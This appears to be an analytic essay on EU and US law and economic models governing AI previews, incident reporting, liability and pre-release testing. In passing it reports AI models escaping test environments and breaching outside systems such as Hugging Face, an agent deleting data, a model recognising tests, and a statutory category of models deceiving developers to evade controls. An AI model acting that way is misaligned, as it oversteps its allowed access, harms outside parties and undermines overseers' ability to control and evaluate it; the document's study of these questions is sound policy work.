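Suppose a German manufacturer sells a voice-controlled oven in 2027 that runs on a developer's new preview model. The owner asks the oven to keep dinner warm. The model sets the highest temperature and leaves it on, and the oven has no automatic cut-off. A fire starts and injures the owner.

Articles 60 and 61 don't protect the owner, because the oven is already on sale and is probably not high-risk. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the "safety components" that can make a product high-risk to those meant to prevent or reduce danger, which excludes features for convenience or assistance. The owner therefore had no right to a consent form about the unfinished model.

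The code applies to the developer, assuming the developer has signed it and the model poses systemic risk. A kitchen fire is not one of the four risks the developer had to assess before release. But if the burns are serious, the developer must report them to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that the model played a part in them.

Under the Directive, the owner can claim from the oven maker for the unsafe oven, and from the developer if a defect in the model made the oven unsafe. If both are liable, the owner can collect the full compensation from either. The developer might avoid liability by proving that the fault lay entirely in the oven's design, such as the missing cut-off. The oven maker would then pay the whole amount.

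Suppose the owner's burns lead to €40,000 in treatment and lost wages, repairs to the kitchen cost €20,000, and recovering family photographs from a damaged computer costs €1,000. The owner can claim this €61,000, and possibly damages for pain under national law. The Directive does not cover the €1,500 oven, a €2,000 laptop used only for work, or €8,000 in sales lost by a café downstairs that had to close. A neighbour who was burned could also claim, even if they had not known about the oven.

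| Instrument | Developer of the model | Deployer (the oven maker) | What the beta label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 60 and 61 | Do not apply | Do not apply | Nothing |
| Code of practice | Must report a serious injury | Not covered | Nothing, because a commercial preview counts as released |
| Product Liability Directive | Liable if the model was defective and made the oven unsafe | Liable for the unsafe oven | Cannot reduce the owner's rights, but may affect how the companies share the cost |

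The owner probably never saw the beta label, and under the Directive a contract cannot exclude or limit liability to an injured person. The label could still help the developer against the oven maker. If the oven maker pays the €61,000 and tries to recover part of it from the developer, a clause like Anthropic's might limit the recovery to $1,000. The developer could also argue that it had warned against using the preview in finished products, though that argument would be weaker if the developer knew about the oven and kept supplying the model.

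### Whether the research exemption covers tests that reach outsiders

During a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a customer at the time. The AI Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. Lawyers and officials disagree about whether this exemption applies when a test affects someone outside the laboratory.

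The case for the exemption starts with its wording. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery et al., 2025) states that the Act does not cover models used for research or prototyping before release. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around placing things on the market. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), he thinks applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation.

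The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the obligation to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This makes practical sense, because a developer must start work before release to have the model assessed by then. But it doesn't settle what happens if the developer never releases the model.

A model may also count as already in service when employees use it inside the company. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use, along with the objections to them. One relies on the rule that a company can put an AI system into service for its own use. On this view, the research exemption covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns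 companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The question matters in practice because OpenAI found in its technical report that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

The Act also excludes real-world testing from the exemption, but it defines such testing as a trial outside a laboratory or simulation, meant to gather data on whether a system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI intended its test to stay inside a closed environment, so a court might find that the accidental escape was not real-world testing, even though it did more harm than many authorised tests would.

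The Commission has the stronger argument for models that eventually go on sale, because the quality of the earlier assessment is part of what the Act requires. For a model that stays inside the company, the wording favours the developer unless the internal use counts as deployment. Research is exempt because it normally exposes nobody else to harm, which is no longer true when a test reaches another company's systems. But a rule that applied only after a model escaped would come too late to make the developer build a secure test environment. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring containment for any test of a model with dangerous abilities, while leaving ordinary research exempt.

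The same uncertainty affects reporting. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that breach to the AI Office. According to Soares, it failed to report an incident in May in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

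#### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, including developers based in the United States. A lawyer told The Next Web that a company can be fined solely for refusing a request or giving misleading answers.

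By October, the inquiry had turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

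Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin in December or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would make the exemption central to the case. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

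A finding against the companies could lead to fines or restrictions on their models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could answer a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they can require, such as cutting a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the fault. Hugging Face would still have to seek any compensation under national law, because the Product Liability Directive does not allow companies to claim.

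## United States law and proposals on disclosure and liability

Outside fields such as medicine, no federal law requires an American developer to finish a safety evaluation before it sells a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models that cover published safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. State tort law still mostly governs compensation for injured people, and two proposals would change it in opposite directions.

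### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A hospital that only uses someone else's model has no duties under the law.

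A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, but the developer chooses the tests and thresholds. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews the results before deploying the model.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The definition excludes an agent that deletes one firm's database or a chatbot that gives one patient the wrong dose.

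The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report can be part of a system card. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Google's delay of several weeks in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule.

The report doesn't have to list the tests that are still running, but the developer may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which limits what it can imply about those tests. The developer has no duty to publish the remaining results later unless it deploys a substantially modified version of the model. Its own framework defines when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report.

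#### Whether a preview counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Evaluators such as METR or Apollo Research can therefore test a model before its transparency report exists. This is sensible because the report is supposed to describe their involvement.

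Customer previews are harder to classify. Project Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their own software, so their access was probably deployment. A programme that gives businesses an unreleased product to try on test data is closer to evaluation. OpenAI's terms say its betas are for testing and evaluation, so it could argue that none of them is a deployment. That argument would be weak for a beta that customers pay for and build into their own products. The definition does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's determines the classification.

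If the exclusion applies, the developer can wait until general release to publish its report. OpenAI did publish a system card for the GPT-5.6 preview. The duty to report incidents doesn't depend on deployment, so it applies even if only testers have the model.

#### Incidents and penalties

A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. AGORA's copy of the law lists four kinds of incident:

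- theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face breach led to no reported injuries, so it would probably have qualified only under the last description. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, has a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, so other customers may never learn which model was involved.

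A developer may not punish employees who assess these risks if they tell the attorney general that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An evaluator could therefore report an employer that dropped a test promised in its framework.

Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53. The penalties apply only to large developers and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year (about $1.4 million a day). None of the penalty money goes to injured people, although SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact.

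A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which was the basis of the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. A commitment in the framework to finish a test after release is therefore legally binding, but a company that never makes one has no such duty, so cautious lawyers have a reason to keep the framework vague. Public criticism of a weak framework may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

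### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

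The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition of "deploy" as SB 53, including the exclusion for evaluation, and nearly the same rules on frameworks and transparency reports.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred |
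| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Schedule for reporting on risks from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
| Lawsuits by injured people under the Act | None; only the attorney general can seek penalties | Expressly none |

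DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York also gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which California's agency lacks. The department might use it to specify in more detail what a transparency report must contain, such as which assessments are unfinished. Large developers will have to pay for the office that supervises them.

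Illinois went further in one respect by requiring independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. An auditor could discover that a developer never ran a promised test, whereas California's attorney general may depend on an employee or an outside critic to notice.

#### Federal attempts to override the states

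By early December 2026, federal action had apparently not displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to DWT, an executive order by President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, but the order doesn't itself repeal those laws. A bipartisan House draft in June proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Writing on 7 December in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) still considered a federal standard only a possibility and expected the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections.

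### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president stressed at the announcement that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

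The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since accepted. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

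California and New York require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but neither law requires an audit. The accord therefore goes further than either law, if the companies keep to it. However, it sets no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on time and still release its next model before an audit is complete. The auditor also works for the company, which can choose a different one the next year.

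A customer probably cannot enforce the accord, because it is a promise to the government. California might be able to enforce part of it indirectly, because a large developer violates SB 53 if it writes the outside audit into its published framework and then fails to carry it out.

### The model liability bill

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, released a model bill for state legislatures called the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer, even if customers only use the model over the internet. OpenAI's argument in the *Raine* litigation that ChatGPT is a service would fail in any state that passed the bill, at least for harm after the bill took effect.

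The claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective and caused the harm, but could use weak testing as evidence of the defect. Courts would consider whether the tests before deployment were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. They would ask whether outside attackers had enough time and access, whether the developer tested the controls under realistic conditions, and whether it retested after a significant change. The UK's AI Security Institute had three days to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, and a court would probably consider an evaluation like that alongside the longer tests Anthropic ran itself.

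An unfinished evaluation would not automatically make a model defective. A developer could show that its other tests were adequate, or that finishing the evaluation would not have revealed the fault. But it could not escape liability merely by showing that it had complied with regulations, that it had followed industry practice, or that the model had acted unexpectedly.

A developer's main special defence would be to prove that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and changes to the model's instructions would not count as substantial alterations.

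#### What would change for deployers

The bill would make developers, distributors and deployers who contributed to the harm jointly and severally liable. It would also void contract terms that require other companies to indemnify the developer or that limit claims under the bill.

Suppose a defective model injures a hospital patient, the damages are $500,000, and a court attributes 80% of the responsibility to the developer and 20% to the hospital. If the hospital pays the patient in full, it could recover $400,000 from the developer, but Anthropic's current beta terms would limit that recovery to $1,000.

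Deployers would also take on some risk. Under the bill, anyone who uses a frontier model is a deployer, even if they use it only for their own purposes, so a small clinic could have to pay the whole $500,000 and then try to recover the developer's share. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the clinic would bear that share too.

#### The reason to keep testing

Under the bill, courts would also consider how well the developer monitored the model after release. The developer would have to keep records of its evaluations for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, a court could assume they would have counted against it. This addresses a familiar worry that liability will lead companies to avoid tests whose results could be used against them in court. A developer that avoided testing would also have little evidence to defend itself with.

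This gives developers a financial reason to finish an evaluation after release, but it does not require them to finish or set a deadline. The incentive is weaker for harms that rarely lead to lawsuits, such as small losses spread over thousands of users.

### Protection for certified developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission should license private organisations to set safety standards for AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join. One that met the standards would receive a certificate, be audited each year, and be immune from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

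The immunity would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm is a model that escapes a test environment and defrauds strangers, so Hugging Face could still have sued OpenAI over the July breach.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People cheated by a fraudster over the phone can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, so a developer could end up paying for much of what people do with it. Juries without technical expertise would in effect write the safety standards, and claimants would pursue the richest company instead of the most culpable one. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal programme for routine vaccine injuries.

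The telephone comparison is weaker for AI developers that can watch for misuse as it happens, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.6 preview. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards he wants developers to have. The vaccine comparison is also incomplete because Ball's plan includes no compensation fund, so some victims would lose a claim and receive nothing in return.

| | Future of Life Institute's bill | Ball's proposal |
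|---|---|---|
| Who may sue the developer | Anyone with a claim under the state's product liability law | Anyone with an ordinary tort claim, except over misuse by others if the developer is certified |
| What the claimant must prove | A defect, harm and a causal link | In a misuse case, that the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent; otherwise the ordinary rules |
| Main defence | Someone else substantially altered the model and so caused the harm | Certification |
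| Deployers | Jointly liable if they contributed, but free of any duty to indemnify the developer | Mostly under existing law; firms that heavily modify models might get their own certifying bodies |
| Unfinished evaluation | Evidence that the model was defective | A breach only if the private standards required its completion |

The proposals differ most when a third party is hurt by misuse. Suppose a criminal uses a model to disable a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the patient could claim compensation from the developer if its inadequate safeguards against such misuse helped cause the injury. Under Ball's plan, a certified developer would owe nothing unless it had behaved very badly, and the criminal may be unable to compensate the patient.

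Ball's immunity would not apply when an agent deletes data during an ordinary task, as at PocketOS, because nobody has misused the agent. It is less clear whether the immunity would apply in *Raine*, where OpenAI accused the teenager of misusing ChatGPT. A law based on Ball's plan would need to define misuse carefully, or developers could describe many of their models' failures as misuse.

#### Who would enforce the standards

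A company that broke the private standards could lose its immunity, which would be a strong incentive to finish any test the standards required. Ball's plan is therefore more demanding than the Right to Try shield, which covers even gross negligence by a drug company. But Ball lets the private organisations decide what the standards require, and his plan doesn't oblige them to include finishing tests after release.

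A yearly audit may also be too infrequent. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and at that pace a developer would release five models between audits. Ball proposes certifying the company instead of each model, partly because models change so quickly. An auditor could then examine how the company handles unfinished tests in general, but customers would learn less about the particular preview they are using.

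Developers might choose the most lenient certifying organisation. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent organisation's licence, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. He calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. Because only a few companies build the most advanced models, a revocation could expose several of them to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

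### Approval before deployment

In September 2026, senators were discussing a different approach, a bill that would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relies on a Reuters report. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not yet published a text.

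A power to block releases is weaker than the FDA's system for drugs. A drug company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it, whereas a developer could release a model unless the government acted to stop it. An understaffed agency would therefore let models through, but under a licensing requirement it would delay them.

#### What to test

The FDA can ask whether a drug works for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. The senators would limit the examination to catastrophic risks, and Ted Cruz, one of the three leading the talks, has mentioned biological and nuclear threats. This limit makes an examination feasible, but it would exclude most of the harms that customers of a preview are likely to suffer.

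Choosing which models to examine is also difficult. Ball points out that thresholds based on a model's characteristics soon cover smaller firms as the technology advances. Some older thresholds also missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from training at a later stage. A regulator that chose well would still face the problem Apollo Research had with Claude Opus 4.6, which often recognised that it might be in a test.

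#### Who is competent to judge

The Senate negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Developers know their models best but profit from a favourable result. Government experts do not, but they need access to the models and enough skilled staff.

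The export controls that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks show how damaging a government misjudgement can be. A right to appeal would help, but judges would have to assess technical evidence that experts dispute.

#### Delay

After a six-month review, customers might receive a model that its developer had already surpassed. Delay can also reduce safety, for instance if defenders have to wait for a model that finds flaws in their software. A fixed time limit would reduce these problems, and the voluntary reviews under the June 2026 executive order last at most 30 days. But a short limit could make reviews as hurried as the evaluations developers already conduct.

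Requiring government approval before release gives a developer its best reason to finish an evaluation first, but if the government's power covered only new releases, nobody would have a duty to complete the remaining tests afterwards. The developer would have more reason to complete them if the government could also withdraw a model already on sale, though withdrawal would have to be much faster than it was for Makena.

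## Economic models of testing, withdrawal and liability

The Future of Life Institute's bill would increase AI developers' liability, while Ball's plan would reduce it for certified developers. Economists have studied when each approach leaves society better off. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) analyses a firm that can test a risky product before launch and keep learning about it afterwards. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) analyses a bank that gets a powerful AI model before an attacker does.

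### A launch decision in numbers

A simplified case with one period and no testing shows why the size of the liability matters. Suppose society, including the firm, gains 10 if a product is safe and loses 50 if it is unsafe. If p is the probability that the product is safe, the expected gain from launching it is 10p − 50(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

The firm earns 6 either way, so it launches no matter how small p is. If the product is safe, the remaining 4 of the benefit goes to other people, which economists call a positive externality.

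If the firm must pay 36 when the product turns out to be unsafe, it loses 30 in the bad case and still earns 6 in the good one. It then launches only if 6p is greater than 30(1 − p), which again requires p to be above 5/6. The firm's decision now matches the one that is best for society, because it receives 60% of society's gain and bears 60% of society's loss.

Full compensation would be more than 36. Society's loss of 50 is net of the firm's earnings of 6, so other people lose 56. A firm that had to pay 56 would bear society's whole loss but receive only 60% of the gain, so it would launch only if the product's chance of being safe were above about 89%. At 87%, a launch would be worth 2.2 to society on average, but the firm would expect to lose about 1.3 and would not launch.

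| What the firm pays if the product is unsafe | Probability of safety above which it launches |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any |
| 18 | 67% |
| 36 | 83%, the same as for society |
| 56 (full compensation) | 89% |

Full compensation gives the right threshold only if the firm captures the whole benefit of a safe product.

### Three thresholds

Henry and colleagues add time to this decision. Before launch, the firm pays for tests, and each result raises or lowers the probability that the product is safe. After launch, evidence from ordinary use costs nothing to collect, but people suffer harm while it accumulates if the product is bad. A planner who cared about everyone's welfare would use three thresholds:

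- abandon an unlaunched product if the probability of safety falls to the lowest threshold
- withdraw a launched product if the probability falls to the middle threshold
- launch a product if the probability rises to the highest threshold.

Between the lowest and highest thresholds, the planner keeps testing an unlaunched product. Testing exposes few people to harm, so a product that is too risky to leave on sale may still be worth testing. It can also be worth keeping a product on sale with weaker evidence than its launch would require. In the example, a product with an 80% chance of being safe causes society an expected loss of 2 per period, but keeping it on sale for a while may still be worthwhile because further evidence could show that it is safe.

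Henry and colleagues assume that customers do not react to news about safety, which they consider reasonable when the evidence is technical or the harm comes all at once. An unregulated firm then earns the same whether its product is good or bad. No test result would change its decision, so it launches at once without paying for tests and never withdraws. AI customers do react to some faults. For example, a business may cancel an agent that deletes its data. A developer therefore has some reason to test even without regulation, but less reason to look for rare faults or for harm to third parties.

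### How each rule changes the firm's choices

#### Liability

In this analysis, the firm is strictly liable, and the amount it owes grows for as long as a bad product stays on sale. A government can set the rate so that the firm withdraws the product at the right moment, just as a payment of 36 produced the right launch threshold in the example. But the firm then gets only 60% of the value of good evidence and pays the whole cost of producing it, so it abandons some products too early and launches others after too little testing.

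The best liability rate depends on how promising the product looks at the start. Lower liability encourages the firm to keep testing when the early evidence is poor, while higher liability discourages it from launching too soon when the early evidence is good. The best rate is below full compensation whenever other people share in the benefit.

#### Withdrawal orders

A regulator could instead order the firm to withdraw at the same threshold without charging it for harm. The firm would keep everything it earned before withdrawing, so a launch would be worth more to it and it would pay for more tests before giving up. It would do some testing however much tests cost, because it would immediately have to withdraw a product launched at the threshold.

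The firm could launch earlier or later than it would under liability. It has a reason to collect extra good results first, so that a few bad ones after launch don't trigger withdrawal. But it also expects higher profits from being on the market than it would under liability, so waiting costs it more. In the case that Henry and colleagues concentrate on, the cost of waiting matters more, and the firm launches earlier. Accelerated approval gives drug companies a similar reason to hurry, since they keep what they earn from a drug that later fails.

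#### Approval

A regulator with approval power controls launch and withdrawal, but it can't make the firm continue testing. Suppose the product in the example has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe product always passes a certain test, and an unsafe one passes 10% of the time. The regulator will approve the product only if it passes.

The test is worth 7 to society, which has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 2% chance of losing 50. It is worth 4.92 to a firm without liability, which has an 82% chance of earning 6. If the firm must also pay 36 when the product is unsafe, the test is worth only 4.2 to it. If the test costs 4.5, running it would benefit society, but the firm will run it only if it isn't liable.

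A firm that captures more of the benefit may test too much. If it earned 10 instead of 6, the test would be worth 8.2 to the firm without liability but still only 7 to society. If the test cost 7.5, the firm would pay for it even though it cost more than it was worth to society. Full compensation would reduce the test's value to the firm to 7, and the firm would abandon the product instead, which is the best outcome for society.

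### When to remove liability

Henry and colleagues favour removing liability when so much of the benefit goes to other people that the firm would otherwise test too little. The regulator should then also set somewhat lower standards for approval and withdrawal, to encourage the firm to continue. When less of the benefit goes to others, the regulator should set both standards at the level best for society and use liability to discourage excessive testing.

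On this view, whether patients should be able to sue after approval depends on how much the product benefits people other than its maker. *Wyeth* allows such suits for drugs, while *Riegel* mostly bars them for devices. Henry and colleagues think that drugs provide large benefits to people other than the maker, aircraft moderate ones and most ordinary products none. For a COVID-19 vaccine, they recommend earlier approval and no liability.

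The argument applies where a regulator approves the launch and can order a withdrawal, so it does not support a contract that removes liability for an AI preview when nobody has those powers. Without them, removing liability leaves the firm free to launch at once. Third parties may still be able to sue over a preview, but a developer that is not liable to its customers has less reason to test. Certification under Ball's plan could partly replace approval if the private standards required enough testing.

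Henry and colleagues are also interested in total welfare, which a payment from a firm to a victim does not change, so liability matters in their analysis only through its effect on the firm's behaviour. A government that removed liability for that reason would still have to decide how to compensate injured people, and a substitute may pay very few of them, as the federal fund for COVID-19 vaccine injuries has.

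A subsidy could encourage testing without removing liability. In the example where the test costs 4.5, a payment slightly above 0.3 would persuade the firm to run it. Henry and colleagues accept that unlimited subsidies for testing could produce the best outcome, but point out that someone must finance them and that officials may not know what a test is worth. Government institutes that evaluate AI models at public expense already provide a small subsidy of this kind.

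The evidence on whether liability discourages innovation is mixed. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which greater liability risk for medical implants reduced innovation further up the supply chain, and note that some earlier research had found otherwise.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil defends strict liability for frontier AI. He compares developing it to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, both of which already carry strict liability. This argument is strongest where no regulator approves models, because the prospect of paying damages is one of the few financial reasons to finish an evaluation.

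Whether liability deters a launch also depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. Suppose a developer is 98% sure that its product is safe, but the evidence supports only 70%. Even if it must pay 36 for an unsafe product, it expects to earn about 5.3 and launches, although society should expect to lose 8. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that taxing AI for the harm it imposes on society similarly falls short because beliefs about the risk differ and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited experiment, then use the evidence to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

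### A bank with early access

Gans models a different use of early access, in which a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. If the bank gets the AI model first, it has time to remove flaws before the attack begins. It works harder during that time if it has to pay more of the cost of a breach.

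#### Why partial liability can be best

A bank that searches harder for flaws also gives the attacker a reason to exploit them sooner, before they are gone. The extra spending on defence can then exceed the harm it prevents.

Suppose a breach would cause harm of 100. These numbers are illustrative and not from Gans. A bank that has to pay half the harm spends 10 on defence and leaves a 20% chance of a breach, so the total expected cost, defence plus expected harm, is 30. A bank that has to pay all of it spends 18, but the attacker searches faster, so the chance of a breach is 15% and the total is 33. If the attacker had kept to the same pace, the chance would have fallen to 10% and the total to 28. The bank can't reduce the total below 33 by going back to spending 10, because with the attacker already searching faster, the chance would rise to 26% and the total to 36.

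#### Why longer preparation supports higher liability

The attacker can't use the model to respond to the bank's repairs until it has access. A longer head start therefore makes additional defence more effective, so Gans finds that liability should be at least as high as with a shorter one. If the head start is long enough, full liability can be best.

| Head start | Bank's share of the harm | Spending on defence | Chance of a breach | Total expected cost |
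|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | 10 | 20% | 30 |
| None | All | 18 | 15% | 33 |
| Long | Half | 10 | 15% | 25 |
| Long | All | 18 | 5% | 23 |

Full liability raises the total cost by 3 when there is no head start and lowers it by 2 when the head start is long. Gans's results apply when the bank's initial exposure is small, so they may not extend to an organisation whose old software has many flaws.

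#### Withholding, staged access or immediate release

Everyone else has to wait while the bank prepares. Suppose general access to the model is worth 40 to other people, and the delay from the head start reduces that value by 4. Staged access with full liability is then worth 40 − 4 − 23 = 13, and immediate release with half liability is worth 40 − 30 = 10, so staged access is better. If the delay reduced the value by 10, staged access would be worth 7 and immediate release would be better.

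If general access were worth only 20, both kinds of release would do more harm than good, and the developer should withhold the model. This assumes that the attacker can do nothing without the model. Gans also finds cases for a compromise, with a shorter head start and partial liability. The more valuable general access is, the stronger the case can be for reducing both the head start and liability.

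Better AI models can help both the bank and the attacker search more productively. Gans finds that this makes staged access the better choice in more situations but does not necessarily require a longer head start, perhaps because the bank also finishes its repairs sooner.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) also finds an advantage in giving defenders a model first. A defender has to find a flaw, write and test a repair, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker needs only a working attack, and can sometimes derive one from the published repair. If both get the model at the same time, the attacker keeps this advantage. If neither gets it, both continue with older tools.

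Landolt and colleagues estimated how much the AI models would help each side by consulting a panel of language models, so their numbers are uncertain. They also assume the developer values the defender's welfare. A developer that did not have to pay for any of the harm might choose a shorter head start than they recommend.

A head start helps only the organisations that receive it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that independent researchers and firms outside Project Glasswing could use only much weaker models. Gans considers only one bank, but if there are many, those without early access may face a better-equipped attacker before they have made any repairs, which would weaken the case for holding them fully liable.

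### Harm that is irreversible or very large

Henry and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw a product without extra cost and that its liability grows while a bad product stays on sale. If all the harm comes at once, liability no longer gives the firm a reason to withdraw the product after the accident, and a regulator has to order the withdrawal.

*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) models a regulator that can learn an activity's effects only by allowing it. In this model, the regulator should block the activity beforehand if it expects more harm than benefit and the cost of reversal is high enough.

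A trial of the product with an 80% chance of being safe can be worthwhile if one period of use reveals whether it is safe. Society expects to lose 2 in that period. In the next, it gains 10 if the product is safe, which adds an expected 8. If the product is unsafe, the regulator has it removed at a cost of k, which subtracts an expected 0.2k. The expected value of allowing the product is therefore 6 − 0.2k, which is positive if removal costs less than 30.

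A hosted AI model may be easy to withdraw, but one published for download is not, so a downloadable model that looks harmful on balance needs a finished evaluation before release. Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that a firm can deliberately make reversal harder. They give the example of Facebook, which made a break-up harder by starting to integrate WhatsApp with its own platform after buying it. A preview that hospitals have built into their daily work would be similarly hard to withdraw, which is a reason to limit how much customers rely on previews.

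Very large potential harm also raises the standard of evidence. If the harm to society from an unsafe product were 50,000 instead of 50, a launch would be worthwhile only if the probability that the product is safe were above 99.98%. A short evaluation is unlikely to justify that much confidence.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm cannot lose more than it has. Suppose the firm in the first example would owe 36 if its product were unsafe but has only 15, including the 6 it earned from the launch. It then risks a net loss of 9 instead of 30, and will launch if the probability that the product is safe is above 60%. At that threshold, the expected loss to society is 14.

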